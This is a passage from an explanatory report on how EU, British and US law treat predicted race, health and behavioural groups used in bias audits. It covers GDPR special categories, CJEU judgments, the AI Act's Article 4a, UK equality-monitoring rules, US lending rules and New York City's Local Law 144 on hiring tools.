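None of these measures gives people control over how a system classifies them. Andrus and Villeneuve criticise anonymisation and encryption for this reason, since both stop outsiders from reading a label but don't stop the label from being wrong or unwanted. They favour data cooperatives and data trusts, in which people pool their data and help decide on categories and uses, or appoint a trustee to decide for them. These arrangements address more of the objections than deletion does, but they require people to join, and if members are paid,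 poorer people may give up more of their privacy.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, biometric identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender, age and income are not on the list, so the shop's original questions about women and poorer customers fall outside the strictest rules. But a predicted gender is still personal data, so the shop needs a lawful basis for creating it, must be open with customers about it, and may not process more data than it needs.

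For race and health, the main question is whether a guess counts as special category data. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has repeatedly read the rules broadly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that data fall into a special category if someone can work out sensitive information from them by comparison or deduction. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the data included the name of a man's spouse, which revealed his sexual orientation.

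The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) judgment is closer to the shop's situation. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a rival sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. Customers had entered their names, delivery addresses and product details. Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, had recommended a narrower test. According to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Szpunar wanted such data to count as health data only if they revealed someone's health with some certainty, since people often buy these medicines when they aren't ill.

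The CJEU disagreed and held that the orders were health data because they connect a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, even if it is only probable that the customer will take it. The protection also applies if the medicine is for someone else who can be identified from the data. The Court repeated its earlier view that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

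A prediction that a customer is Black or has diabetes is therefore almost certainly special-category data in the EU, even if the classifier is inaccurate. Papageorgiou reaches the same conclusion by comparing predictions with opinions, since the Court held in 2017 that an opinion about a person can be personal data. She thinks the surnames, postcodes or purchases used to make the prediction may become sensitive too.

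Some legal scholars worry that almost all data will become sensitive on this reading. They have proposed narrower tests, under which data count as sensitive only if the company intends to infer something sensitive or can do so reliably. An intention test wouldn't help an auditor who predicts race, because the auditor intends to make that inference. A reliability test might exclude a weak classifier, but the Court has set no minimum accuracy. An auditor who argued that the labels were too inaccurate for the law to protect would also have trouble justifying their use in the audit.

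Behavioural groups are harder to classify. The top 5% of customers by spending may include somewhat more people of one ethnic origin than another, but nobody could deduce a member's origin from that, so such a group is probably ordinary personal data. A group of customers who buy glucose test strips is also behavioural, but it points to a health condition, and a group who buy halal meat may point to a religion. Papageorgiou notes that under an intention test, the law might treat a rough signal of unfairness more leniently if the auditor draws no conclusion about anyone's sensitive attributes. The Court ignores intention, so an auditor can't rely on the group's name. It is safer to ask what an outsider could deduce about someone from learning that they belong to the group.

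An estimate such as "8% of our customers are Black" may not be personal data, because it isn't linked to an individual. This is an advantage of quantification, the method described earlier for estimating a group's share without relying on individual labels. But if the shop runs a race classifier on every customer to get the estimate, it still processes sensitive data, even if it saves only the total.

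A draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have limited the special categories to information that "directly reveals" something sensitive. Inferences, such as a political opinion guessed from someone's browsing, would have lost this protection (Digital Watch, *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*). The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

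The member states' governments and the European Parliament still have to negotiate other GDPR amendments. The governments agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Court's broad reading applies until the two sides agree on something different.

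### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for bias audits. Article 10(5) originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception didn't cover a shop's product recommender, which isn't on the high-risk list.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to "deployers", the organisations that use a system. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Most duties for systems used in hiring and credit don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but companies can already use the permission to prepare for them.

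A company must meet all of these conditions. The right-hand column applies them to an audit of the shop's recommender by predicted race:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | It must explain why, for example, invented customers wouldn't answer the question |
| Technical limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Marketing and pricing systems can't read the labels, and codes replace customers' names |
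| Strict control and documentation of access | Only named staff can open the labels, and the shop records when they do |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | An outside auditor may not be able to see the labels |
| Deletion once the shop has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can't keep the labels for next year's audit |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | It must be able to justify the choice to a regulator |

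The rule on other parties conflicts with the advice to use a separate auditor. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a contractor working under the shop's instructions counts as another party. The permission covers only providers and deployers, so an independent researcher would need a different exception under the GDPR, such as explicit consent.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the company must also be looking for a bias that is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The lawmakers give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. EU law forbids racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but it is far from clear that slightly worse product recommendations would qualify. A system that decided who could pay by instalments would be a clearer case. Article 4a doesn't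 oblige any company to look for bias.

"Strictly necessary" is probably the hardest condition to meet. The EU's data protection authorities insisted on it in January 2026, when they asked lawmakers to define the scope of the permission clearly, according to the National Law Review. Papageorgiou analysed the same words in the old Article 10(5). Her test compares predicting an attribute with asking people for it, based on how intrusive each method is, how well it works and whether the company can reasonably be expected to use it.

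Predicting people's group membership is more intrusive than asking them in several ways, because it uses additional data and gives them no say. But asking creates a record of true answers, which is easier to misuse. True answers also measure disparities more accurately, while predictions are cheaper and often available immediately. Papageorgiou says that lower cost and convenience don't make a method more effective, although the law doesn't require anything prohibitively expensive. She concludes that the choice depends on the case. She also isn't sure how much the word "strictly" adds, since it could mean that a company may process sensitive data only if it can't detect the bias any other way.

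The shop would struggle to pass this test if it predicted every customer's race, because it could survey a sample of customers instead. Explicit consent is a separate exception, so a voluntary survey wouldn't need Article 4a. The shop would need some true labels anyway to check its predictions. Its argument for prediction would be much stronger if it had tried a survey and hardly anyone had answered. The strict necessity test doesn't apply to a behavioural group that reveals nothing sensitive.

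### British rules on proxies

Britain kept the GDPR's list of special categories after leaving the EU. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that predicting demographics for a bias audit will likely involve special-category data when the attribute is on that list, whether or not the predictions are right. It considered proxies justifiable in only a few situations:

- The prediction is more relevant than the true attribute, as when Airbnb measured the race that hosts perceive.
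- The method doesn't identify individuals, because it uses invented customers or large groups.
- No better way to get the data exists.

The Centre advised against predicting characteristics that can't be observed, such as sexual orientation. It also found less public support for proxies than for sharing data with a third party. Only 36% of people said they were fairly comfortable with proxies, and 23% were uncomfortable.

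An exception in British law lets a company process certain special-category data, including race and health, without consent if this is necessary to monitor equality between groups. The exception doesn't cover measures or decisions about a particular person. It could therefore allow a shop to compare recommendations by predicted race, but not to change someone's recommendations because of their predicted race.

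The British regulator's guidance, which Rocher quotes, gives more weight to certainty and purpose than the EU's court does. Under the guidance, an inference is likely to be special-category data if the company can make it with reasonable certainty. Names count as such data when a company processes them specifically because they indicate ethnicity or religion. A ranking of customers by spending would therefore be ordinary personal data if the shop uses it to study spending. Membership of a behavioural group could be sensitive if the shop chose the group because most of its members shared an ethnic origin. British courts may take account of recent EU judgments but don't have to follow them. Parliament amended data protection law in 2025, so an auditor should check the current guidance before relying on advice from 2022 or 2023.

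A gap between behavioural groups is weak evidence of unlawful discrimination under British law. The Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics such as race, sex and age, but not poverty, so worse service for low spenders isn't unlawful discrimination in itself. It could be indirect discrimination if it put a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the shop couldn't justify it, but showing that would require evidence about the protected group. By using behavioural groups, the shop avoids much of the privacy problem but learns little about whether it has broken equality law.

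### American rules on lending and hiring

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so companies there face fewer limits on predicting group membership. Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law bars companies from asking people for sensitive attributes but not from using those attributes to test for discrimination. This pushes companies towards predicting the attributes instead. A lender can generally predict its borrowers' race to measure racial gaps in its lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids it from using the same prediction to decide who gets a loan, because that would treat people differently by race.

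The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rules reject liability for disparate impact under the Act used in the case against the car lender Ally, so finding a gap no longer has the same consequences. Suppose a lender charges higher interest to people who often shop late at night, and an audit using predicted race shows that Black borrowers pay more as a result. Under the new rules, that result alone doesn't break the Act. But if the lender chose late-night shopping in order to charge Black borrowers more, it would be discriminating on purpose, even though behaviour defines the group.

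Lenders still have legal reasons to look for such gaps. Courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute, and in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that also covers home loans.

New York City's law on hiring tools is much stricter about where the labels come from. Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city's 2023 guidance does not let auditors use inferred or imputed demographic data. They have to use applicants' actual data, or test data if there are too few real records.

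An employer that doesn't know its applicants' race therefore can't use BISG to infer it. Comparing behavioural groups, such as people with and without a career break, wouldn't meet the requirement either. The employer must publish the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but the auditor leaves these applicants out of the ratios. Applicants who decline to give their sex or race can therefore distort the result, as they can in a survey.
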